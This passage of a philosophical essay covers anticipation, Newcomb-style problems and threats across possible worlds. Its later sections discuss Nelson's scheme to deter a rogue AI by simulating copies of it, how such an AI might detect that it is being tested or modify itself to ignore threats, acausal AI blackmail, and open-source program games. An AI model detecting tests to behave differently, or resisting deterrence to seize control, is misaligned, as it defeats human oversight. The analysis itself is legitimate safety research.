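But Sider's example doesn't prove that she shouldn't. Sider thinks Mitty cannot anticipate his nights because Mitty keeps waking up with no memory of them. In a variation where Mitty fights crime for a single night and dies at dawn, Sider agrees that the daytime man will be the crime-fighter. The sailor's copies never return to the water with no memory of their rescue, so in this respect her case is closer to the variation.

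The sailor also has a continuation who is still drowning. This makes her case resemble *fission*, in which surgeons divide a person's brain and transplant each half into a different body. According to Sider, Parfit held that the original person ceases to exist but that this is not bad for her, because each of the two later people preserves what matters to her. If this view extends to the sailor, the drowning woman and the rescued copies all preserve what matters to her, and she might have reason both to look forward to rescue and to dread drowning. Turchin's 99.9 per cent would be a probability only if there were a further fact about which of them she will become.

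The view probably does not extend to the sailor. In fission, each half of the brain carries the person's thoughts forward by a physical process. In Turchin's scheme, the AI produces all possible minds at random, so some will match the sailor even though she had no influence on them. Turchin accepts this because he thinks causal connections are irrelevant to identity. Someone who thinks they matter can deny that the copies are the sailor's future. An AI that reconstructed her from surviving records would provide at least a weak causal connection.

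The view that anticipation follows personal continuity is compatible with much of Nesov's evolutionary account. An animal benefits from planning for tomorrow because the same body will carry out the plan and may then have offspring, so selection would favor tying anticipation to the animal's own future. Our ancestors never met copies of themselves, so the future each would live through was always that of one body, and selection could not fit anticipation to cases like the sailor's. Sider finds he cannot reach out in anticipation from Mitty's days to his nights, and says he is not sure why.

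## Can we anticipate results that our decisions control without causing?

Slepnev used "acausal" loosely, so his report that he anticipated acausal control "to a degree" could cover several situations. These differ considerably in what the person deciding can expect to experience.

Suppose you take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. You expect to find a million dollars in it, although your choice did not cause the predictor to put it there. If this is what Slepnev meant, he was right, but causal decision theorists form expectations in the same way. One who takes both boxes is nearly sure the closed one will be empty. He agrees with you about what each of you will find, but disagrees about which choice was rational.

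Ordinary learning could produce this expectation. Gary Drescher suggested imagining practice rounds with play money. After fifty rounds in which the closed box was full whenever you took it alone and empty whenever you took both, you would expect the pattern to continue, even if you had no theory of why it held. Experience could therefore teach us to anticipate results in situations that evolution did not prepare us for.

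But what you expect can depend on your choice even when you have no control over the outcome. In an example from Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge*, it is Christmas Eve, and Santa has put a toy in one of two presents, yours and your sister's, and a lump of coal in the other. You can put a sticker on either present, which makes no difference to who opens which. An oracle who can see the future tells you that the present you will put the sticker on contains the toy. If you put it on your own, you will expect a toy in the morning, and if you put it on your sister's, coal. Gallow, who defends causal decision theory here, says that you control only what it is rational for you to believe. He reports that John Roberts and Huw Price conclude instead that putting the sticker on your own present would cause Santa to have given you the toy.

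Someone who believes in logical control should agree with Gallow. Santa did not predict what you would do, so where he put the toy doesn't depend on your reasoning. Your reasoning affects only which true statement the oracle can make. If you put the sticker on your own present every year, she will predict a toy in the years when Santa gives you one and coal in the others. So Slepnev's report of what he anticipates cannot by itself show that his decisions control anything.

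### When the benefit comes before the decision

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver takes the stranded man to town only if he predicts that the man will pay on arrival. The man has no cash and no way to commit himself to paying, so his life depends on whether he would pay once he reached a cash machine in town.

In the desert, the hitchhiker can anticipate the lift if he is confident that he would pay. By the time he reaches the cash machine, the lift is over. If the driver foresaw his decision by working through the same reasoning, his paying determines what the driver foresaw, but the only result of paying that he can anticipate is having less money. Causal and evidential decision theorists both advise him to keep the money. Under updateless decision theory, he should pay.

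Something similar happens in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the large box if she foresees that you would leave the thousand even after seeing the million. Once you see the million, you can look forward to spending it, but you expect to have it whichever choice you make, and taking both boxes would bring you $1,000 more. By the time you decide, you have already seen the benefit of being someone who leaves the thousand.

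In counterfactual mugging, if you pay Omega $100 after tails, the reward is in the heads world, which is in neither your past nor your future. You may believe that somebody receives $10,000 there, but you cannot anticipate receiving it, because no continuation of your present experience contains it. In the symmetrical variant, Omega asks for money after either result. If you pay after tails in this variant, you have good evidence that you would also have paid after heads, so you can anticipate receiving the $10,000.

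| Decision | Benefit | Kind of control | Where the benefit falls | Will the person deciding experience it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing a dentist about a toothache | Relief | Causal | Her own future | Yes |
| Planting an oak in old age | Shade | Causal | After her death | No |
| Resolving to fight back, before meeting a bully | Fewer attacks | Causal or ambient, depending on how he predicts her | Her own future | Yes |
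| Taking only the closed box | A million dollars | Ambient | Her own future, when she opens it | Yes |
| Paying the driver in town | The lift | Ambient | Her own past | No |
| Leaving the thousand in the transparent box | A million dollars in the large box | Ambient | In view before she decides | She will spend it, but she expects that whatever she decides |
| Paying Omega after tails | $10,000 | Acausal | Another possible world | No |

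These cases suggest that people anticipate what they themselves will observe. They will observe some results of causal control but not others, and the same is true of ambient control.

The proposal has to be about anticipating observations, because the events themselves may already have happened. The predictor filled the large box yesterday, but you haven't yet found the money. Suppose you would leave the thousand whether or not you had seen the million, and the predictor knows this. If a cloth covers the large box until you have chosen, you can look forward to discovering the million, but without the cloth you have already seen it when you choose. Your decision has the same logical connection to the prediction in both cases, so control alone cannot explain why you anticipate the discovery only when the box is covered.

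The proposal also needs an account of whose observations count as yours, so it doesn't settle whether the drowning sailor should anticipate what her rescued copies will see.

Nesov's claim that we do not anticipate acausal control holds in his narrow sense, at least for counterfactual mugging, but he gave the wrong reason for it. The payer doesn't anticipate the reward because she will never see it, and this would be true however anticipation had evolved. The hitchhiker's lift, like the oak's shade, is a counterexample to his description of anticipation as about what we can control. But the hitchhiker's case supports his further claim that we can care about what we do not anticipate, since a hitchhiker who has reached town may think it matters that he is someone who pays.

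Slepnev's report still holds for Newcomb's problem, and for anyone who resolves to fight back and expects bullies to leave her alone as a result. Nesov would call the control in these cases "ambient" unless it is simply causal. So their statements about anticipation are compatible if each man's "acausal" is read in his own sense.

### Can you predict a choice you are still making?

The person who expects a million as she lifts the lid has already chosen. Suppose you are still choosing and assign probability *c* to taking only the closed box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the probability that the box contains the million is 0.99*c* + 0.01(1 − *c*), or 0.01 + 0.98*c*. If *c* is 0.7, you should be about 70 per cent confident that the money is there. If you have no probability for your own choice, you cannot use this calculation to work out how confident to be.

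The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn denied that a deliberating agent can have such a probability. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. He claimed that a rational agent cannot see herself as free to choose an act while also judging how likely she is to perform it. He allowed a trivial exception in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*: she can be certain that she will choose exactly one of her options.

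One argument for the thesis comes from measuring beliefs by bets. Suppose a friend offers to sell you a ticket that pays $10 if you order the soup. You might pay $9 for it, because you can make sure of winning. Your price would then depend on how little you mind having the soup, not on how likely you had thought you were to order it. According to *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, the thesis holds if we define degrees of belief by behaviour, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did, but fails in a trivial extension of Ramsey's model.

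The philosopher James Joyce rejected the thesis in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002). He argued that Levi relied on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and that no plausible account of human agency can do without beliefs about one's own acts. He treats an intention as a belief that helps to justify itself. For example, a diner who becomes confident that she will order the soup has in effect begun to intend it, which makes her more likely to order it. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he added that an agent's beliefs about her own acts are so closely tied to the immediate causes of action that she can create evidence that outweighs any earlier correlation, and is therefore free to believe what she wants about what she will do.

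Joyce nevertheless agreed with Levi that such beliefs are not reasons for acting. In his view, it is always a fallacy to argue that you should do something because you are likely to do it. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, doubts that beliefs about your own future acts are always irrelevant to a decision. In Death in Damascus, for example, the more confident you are that you will flee to Aleppo, the more reason you have to stay.

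Alan Hájek attacked the thesis more broadly in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016). He objected that gaps in an agent's probabilities would spread. Suppose the agent is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going there, he can have none for her worrying. Hájek also found it odd that onlookers could estimate what the agent will do when the agent could not, since the agent usually has better evidence, including evidence about what he wants. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova accepts many of Hájek's criticisms of the arguments for the thesis but replies that he overlooked its most plausible version.

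Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that such gaps are common whenever somebody takes time to revise a belief. They imagine Miss Marple, who is 75 per cent confident that the butler did it. She finds new evidence at lunch and spends the afternoon working out what it means. Until she finishes, it would be misleading to say that she is still 75 per cent confident, but there is no new figure yet. If she thinks that a guilty butler would probably strike again, her confidence about a second murder is unsettled too. Marple has this gap, and the constable doesn't, because she knows about evidence that the constable hasn't noticed.

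Liu and Price's deeper defence draws on the philosopher Richard Moran's account of *transparency*. If somebody asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally answer by considering whether it will rain, without checking yourself for signs of the belief. Similarly, you normally answer a question about what you will do by considering what to do. Liu and Price illustrate this with the owner of a bed and breakfast, who asks a guest each morning whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. After a week in which his predictions are wrong, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order it today. The second question merely repeats the first, since he can answer it only by deciding.

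The guest's phone could predict his order while he was making up his mind. But on this view the phone is not part of the agent, because it is not responsible for the choice. Liu and Price accept that you could call the man and his phone a single agent, or keep using "credence" for an estimate he made before deliberating. Either usage would make the thesis false. In their other paper, Liu and Price also treat Joyce's disagreement with Levi as largely about words.

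*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes what goes wrong when a person only predicts his own conduct. A friend who has come into money says he is going to gamble it away. When you suggest better uses, he agrees they would be better, but says he was only predicting, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. Even if his evidence is excellent, he is treating his own decision as something to speculate about, which the paper calls a kind of bad faith.

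It seems too strong to say that the friend has no belief about what he will do. The example better supports the weaker claim that he cannot use the prediction in place of a decision. Either way, someone who is still deliberating can think about the results of her choice without predicting it. She can judge that the closed box will contain the million if she takes only that box, and that it will be empty if she takes both. Nesov's model agent likewise proves what would follow from each action before it knows which it will take. Once the person decides, she expects the result that she judged would follow from her choice. This supports Nesov's view that anticipation is not fundamental to decision theory, because she forms the expectation only when she decides, so it cannot guide her decision.

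### When you know the outcome first

Sometimes a person knows how things will turn out before she decides. Gallow defines *foreknowledge* as knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. Suppose you can accept a bet that wins $100 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $50 if it lands tails. An oracle tells you that it will land tails. A causal decision theorist who relied on the coin's even chances would value the bet at $25 and advise you to accept it. Gallow thinks this would be terrible advice. The result of the toss doesn't depend on whether you bet, so you should treat it as settled and refuse.

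His case of the pauper is harder. The pauper must go into battle tomorrow and can spend his life savings on armour. He has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with armour and a 10 per cent chance without it. The oracle tells him that he will survive, but not that he would survive whatever he did, so the prediction alone doesn't show that he should save his money. If he buys the armour, it will probably have saved his life, and if he doesn't, he will have been lucky.

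In Newcomb's problem, your choice changes what you expect to find in the opaque box but has no causal influence on what is there. The pauper, by contrast, expects to survive whatever he chooses, even though his choice has a large causal influence on whether he does. Gallow warns that people easily confuse control over their beliefs with control over the world. Someone who judged his influence only by how his expectations changed with his choice would make that mistake in both cases.

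Causal decision theory doesn't give the pauper a stable answer. Gallow sets the value of survival at 10 and the value of the savings at 1. If *b* is the pauper's probability that he will buy the armour, buying is worth 9 + *b* and not buying is worth 11 − 9*b*. Buying therefore looks better if *b* is above one fifth, and keeping the money looks better if it is below. If deliberation crowds out prediction, he has no value of *b* to put into these formulas. Gallow thinks the theory is wrong to make its advice depend on such predictions, but he defends what it implies about the value of each choice.

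You can also have foreknowledge of your own choice. Suppose you can have either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells you that you will take the $1. Gallow says you should still take the $100. He compares this with knowing that you will sleep through an important meeting, which doesn't make it rational to stay in bed. As you reach for the $100, you should become more confident that the oracle was wrong or that you misremembered what she said. If you take the $1, it was never inevitable, even if you knew you would take it.

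Someone might decide to do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicts. They cannot always succeed if the oracle is always right and always reveals her prediction. Askell notes that people usually respond to such puzzles by denying that either the prediction or the rebellion is possible. The rule of "playing chicken with the universe" makes an agent defy any prediction it derives about its own actions, but if its reasoning is sound, it never derives one.

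What you see in the transparent boxes is also evidence of what you will choose, though it was caused by the predictor's forecast, not by your choice. Suppose that half of the people who play would leave the thousand after seeing the million, and that the predictor is right about 99 per cent of people of either kind. Then 99 per cent of those who see the million will do so, and a spectator who sees the full box can be 99 per cent confident that the player will leave the thousand. The player sees the same money, but she can't use the spectator's figure to decide what to do. If she takes both boxes, she will have to conclude that the predictor made a rare mistake, just as someone who took the $100 would have to conclude that the oracle was wrong. But she will still have the million. She can anticipate spending it whichever choice she makes, so any reason she has to leave the thousand must come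 from something other than what she anticipates.

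## Can a threat reach from one possible world to another?

Nesov told Slepnev that a threat against a bully works inside one possible world, but he left open whether a threat could reach from one world to another. Contributors to LessWrong also argued about that in 2010, partly because of an earlier proposal for deterring a dangerous AI.

An ordinary threat, such as the victim's threat to the bully, needs a target who learns of it, a reason for him to believe it, and a response from him that benefits the person making the threat. Suppose Ada and Ben live in different worlds, with no signal passing between them, and Ada wants Ben to leave a forest standing. Ben can learn of her threat only by working out that someone like her exists and what she would do. He has to rely on the same reasoning to believe the threat, since he can't see her commit herself to carrying it out. Ada will never see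 the forest, so she benefits only if she cares about things she cannot observe.

Ada also can't check whether Ben has felled the trees, so she has to predict him. And she can't touch anything in his world, so any penalty has to fall on something in her own world that he cares about. The set-up of counterfactual mugging removes most of these difficulties.

### Two worlds that study the same program

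One commenter in 2010 thought that threats between universes make no sense if every mathematically possible universe exists. Suppose you simulate a universe and press a button that makes its inhabitants suffer. According to the commenter, you have only switched to simulating a different universe, which would have existed anyway, and the original carries on without the suffering. The commenter concluded that people in different universes cannot threaten each other once they understand this. One reply was that you can still change the measure of the different ways a universe continues.

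Another answer was that the commenter had misunderstood control in updateless decision theory, where an agent can control even a program that takes no input. The example was a "universal log program", which runs every possible program and records every step. The log program is very short, and nobody can alter what it writes. But one of the programs it runs describes a mathematician choosing her breakfast, so part of the log depends on what she chooses.

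A sceptic in the thread accepted this but doubted that it helped anyone make threats. If the mathematician is the abstract calculation that settles her choice, she is in the log as much as in her kitchen, so she isn't influencing a foreign world. If she is the person in the kitchen, saying she controls the log is misleading, because the calculation controls both her and the log. Either way, the sceptic couldn't see how the mathematician could threaten a causally separate world or receive a threat from one.

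The reply was that the log program is simple enough for people in any world to study. They may act on what they conclude about it, and they often cannot rule out that some distant agent's decision affects their conclusion. Two causally unconnected worlds can therefore depend on each other if people in both study the same program. On this view, people control their own world in the same sense, except that they don't need to search for themselves in it.

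This shows how two worlds might depend on each other, but to threaten Ben, Ada would also have to find him in the log and work out how he responds to people like her. The log contains Ben along with countless variants of him who would respond differently, much as a library of every possible book contains your biography and every false version of it. The log's short description doesn't make Ada's task any easier, because no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do.

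### Nelson's proposal

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested a way to influence an AI in one possible future through what might happen in another. He posted the idea to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. For simplicity, he imagined only two futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040 and all goes well. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to carry out some calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the Earth into a computer for that calculation, killing everybody.

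Nelson's plan was to promise publicly in 2007 that, if the friendly AI arrived, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI that might have existed, with the same goals and observations. If the copy tried to destroy humanity, he would switch it off before it could finish its calculation, but if it reformed, he would let it finish. The rogue AI of 2040 would have read the whole internet, including the promise, and would be unable to tell whether it was the original or the copy. Nelson also offered a more general promise, to ask the friendly AI which promise would have worked best and then act as though he had made it.

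The promise, made in 2007, reaches both futures by ordinary causation. Only the reward has to cross between them, as in counterfactual mugging. In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga discussed a similar way of deterring a human villain. He concluded that the villain should let himself be deterred, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson thought his own scheme was unlikely to succeed.

Suppose the rogue AI has a 99 per cent chance of completing its calculation if it takes over the Earth and 90 per cent if it spares everyone. A copy that spares people is certain to complete it, and a copy that takes over is certain to fail. If the AI thinks it is a copy with probability *q*, sparing people gives it a chance of 0.9(1 − *q*) + *q*, and taking over gives it 0.99(1 − *q*). Sparing people is better when *q* is above about 8 per cent.

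One objection is that there are too many possible rogue AIs to copy, since each might want a different calculation. A reply was that the friendly AI could copy a random sample. Suppose it runs one copy, drawn with the same odds that each rogue AI had of coming into existence. Any particular rogue AI is then very unlikely to have a copy, but it was just as unlikely to exist, so the number of possibilities cancels out. If the friendly future has a 10 per cent chance, an AI about to decide should give itself a 10 per cent chance of being the copy, which is enough in the example.

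The scheme depends much more on what the AI wants. A calculation done inside a simulation is still a real calculation, so Nelson's AI has something to gain there. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may not count simulated ones, and even if it does, it always wants more. If taking over the Earth would bring it a thousand times as many paperclips as sparing people would in either future, it would hold back only if it were more than 99.9 per cent sure of being a copy.

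A copy may also be able to tell that it is in a simulation. One sceptic pointed to car manufacturers whose engine software recognised an emissions test and restricted emissions only then. A defender of the scheme answered that a copy has never experienced the real world, so it doesn't know how much detail to expect. But Nelson's scheme also requires the original to be unsure. If the original works out that nobody has the resources to simulate a world as detailed as the one it sees, it will conclude that it is real and ignore the promise.

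### Deterrence or trade?

Nesov thought that "AI deterrence" was a poor description. In July 2010 he wrote that it is much better to think of such schemes as taking part in an economy that spans many worlds. Other contributors similarly described Nelson's proposal as cooperation in which the friendly and rogue AIs simulate each other and neither gains by moving first.

A threat differs from an offer in that carrying it out leaves the target worse off than if the two sides had ignored each other. Nelson's promise to switch off a misbehaving copy sounds like a threat, but without the promise, nobody in the friendly future would do the calculation, so there would be no copy.

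| | If the two sides ignore each other | If both keep to the arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly future | People live, no calculation | People live, the calculation succeeds |
| Rogue future | People die, 99% chance that the calculation succeeds | People live, 90% chance that the calculation succeeds |

If the two futures have equal weight and the AI cares equally about the calculation in both, its weighted chance of success is 49.5 per cent without the arrangement (0.5 × 0.99) and 95 per cent with it (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1). Humanity gains too, though it must use some computer time. An AI with these values would accept even if it knew which future it was in, so the trade doesn't rely on fooling it. An AI that cared only about its own surroundings would have no reason to accept once it knew it was the original.

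Nesov's description therefore fits the scheme better than Nelson's does, but Nesov doubted that people could take part. To judge how much of their own world to give up for gains in another, they would need to know their preferences in far more detail than they do. He thought the decision would deteriorate into a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth a life of piety. The quantities would be finite, but too extreme for anyone to estimate. If the chance that a trading partner exists could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a trillion, the largest sacrifice worth making varies by a factor of a million.

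### Why threaten someone who cannot hear you?

A real threat across worlds is harder to arrange than a trade, because the person making it has to be willing to use resources on something that benefits nobody. If Ben fells the trees, punishing him in Ada's world uses up her resources and doesn't bring the trees back. The bully's victim faces the same problem once deterrence has failed, but other people may see her retaliate and be deterred.

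Yudkowsky made this point in 2014 about the idea that a future AI might blackmail people alive today. Such an AI would much prefer that they believe the threat without it having to spend resources on carrying it out. To be confident that it wasn't bluffing, they would need to know in great detail how it makes decisions. No human has that knowledge, and vaguely imagining a powerful being doesn't provide it.

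One reader asked why the AI wouldn't carry out the threat anyway if doing so made people even slightly more likely to comply. It might, if the effect were large enough. Suppose the threatener gains 100 when a target complies and loses 5 when it punishes a refusal, and 1 per cent of targets would comply with a bluff. If a sincere policy of punishment raises compliance to 3 per cent, the threatener gains an extra 2 per target but loses 0.97 × 5 = 4.85 by punishing, so bluffing is better. If the policy raises compliance to 11 per cent, the threatener gains an extra 10 and loses 4.45, so punishing is better. But when targets cannot distinguish a sincere threatener from a bluffer, sincerity doesn't raise compliance, so the threatener gains nothing by punishing.

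About once a month, somebody frightened by such scenarios joins LessWrong and writes about them. Yudkowsky's argument gives these people a good reason to ignore imagined threats when making decisions, because a threatener gains nothing by carrying out a threat that the target cannot examine.

Agents who could examine each other could also defend themselves with a policy of ignoring threats. Suppose that if the target gives in, the target loses 4 and the threatener gains 4, while if the threatener carries out the punishment, the target loses 20 and the threatener loses 1.

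| | Target refuses | Target gives in |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener makes the threat and will carry it out | Threatener −1, target −20 | Threatener 4, target −4 |
| Threatener leaves the target alone | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A threatener who foresees a refusal does better to leave the target alone, so a target who always refuses loses nothing, as long as threateners look at the target's policy before deciding whether to threaten. Functional decision theory advises refusing the blackmailer for the same reason. Schwarz rejected that advice because the blackmail letter has already arrived. The policy should cover only threats, or the target will also miss beneficial trades. To tell threats from trades, the target needs some way to judge what would have happened if the two sides had ignored each other.

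### Clashing commitments

The threatener can use the same trick. If she has already committed to punishing every refusal, a target who looks at her policy does better to give in and lose 4 than to refuse and lose 20. Each side wants the other to treat its policy as fixed. If both commit without looking at the other's policy, the threatener makes her threat, the target refuses, she punishes the target, and both get their worst result in the table.

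A critic of Nelson's proposal objected that the rogue AI could modify itself, before looking at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would then find that commitment already in place. Someone replied that Nelson could resolve to switch off the copy whether or not it understood, and that an AI that realised this might decide not to modify itself. Who goes first here depends on whose policy the other side takes as given, not on dates, since the promise comes decades before the AI exists. Having your policy taken as given is an advantage in the threat game but a serious handicap in rock-paper-scissors.

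A policy of ignoring threats can still be the better choice. If a proportion *t* of threateners commit themselves blindly and the rest check the target's policy first, a target who refuses loses 20*t* on average, and one who gives in loses 4 every time. Refusing is better when *t* is below one in five. If most threateners would rather die than look weak, *t* is high and refusing is much worse than giving in.

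Better reasoners might overcome some of the obstacles that protect humans from such threats. One LessWrong contributor agreed with Yudkowsky that threats between humans and AIs probably don't work, but was "pretty worried" about what happens after people develop advanced AI, when this argument no longer applies. Such reasoners may not need to model each other completely. It is much easier to predict that a stranger will take the larger of two prizes than to predict what she would draw to make a child laugh, because the choice of prize depends on very little about her. But better modelling also helps a target who refuses to give in, because more threateners will see that they have nothing to gain. Better modelling could therefore lead to more threats or fewer, depending on whether targets adapt to threateners or the reverse.

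### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, the economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which the players submit computer programs that choose for them, and each program can read the other's source code. He introduced the concept of *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

Players who care only about themselves can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma if they submit programs that can read each other's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the traditional payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects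 and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. The promise to cooperate is credible because the other program can read it in the code, so the players don't need a reputation or a show of anger.

Requiring identical code is fragile, since one extra space would prevent cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, provided they search for long enough. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each could prove that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate. The proof system can establish this conditional statement, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove that both do cooperate. If each had to simulate the other instead, the first would simulate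 the second simulating the first, and so on without end.

If reasoners in separate worlds could prove such things about each other, they could in principle cooperate without communicating. Threats are less straightforward. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that every ordinary equilibrium in which the players don't randomise remains an equilibrium when they submit programs to play for them. Each player need only submit a program that ignores the other's code and always takes the equilibrium action. Two programs that always defect are therefore in equilibrium too.

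The threat game has two such equilibria. In one, the target always refuses and the threatener leaves the target alone. In the other, the threatener always threatens and the target always gives in. Both remain equilibria when the programs can read each other's code. Reading the code can reveal a commitment, but it doesn't determine which side should give way.

Reading code is also difficult in practice, since no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* proposes using large language models as "approximate interpreters" to estimate what an opponent's program will do. An approximate reader makes mistakes, as the bully does. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that tries to cooperate with programs of its own kind and defect against unconditional defectors, but tells them apart only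 with accuracy *a*, and the two programs' errors are independent. Against such a program, another of the same kind earns 1 + 3*a* − *a*² on average and an unconditional defector earns 5 − 4*a*. The conditional program does better when *a* is above about 63 per cent. Mutual cooperation can therefore persist at these payoffs even when programs often misread each other, though a larger reward for exploiting a cooperator would raise the required accuracy.

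All these results assume that each program receives the other's code. In an experiment, the organisers provide it, so a causal channel exists even if the players never speak. Nobody does this for Ada and Ben, so each would have to work out which programs the other might be running and how much weight to give each program. Ben would also face a version of the No-mega problem, since for every Ada who would punish him for felling the forest, there might be another who would punish him for leaving it standing.
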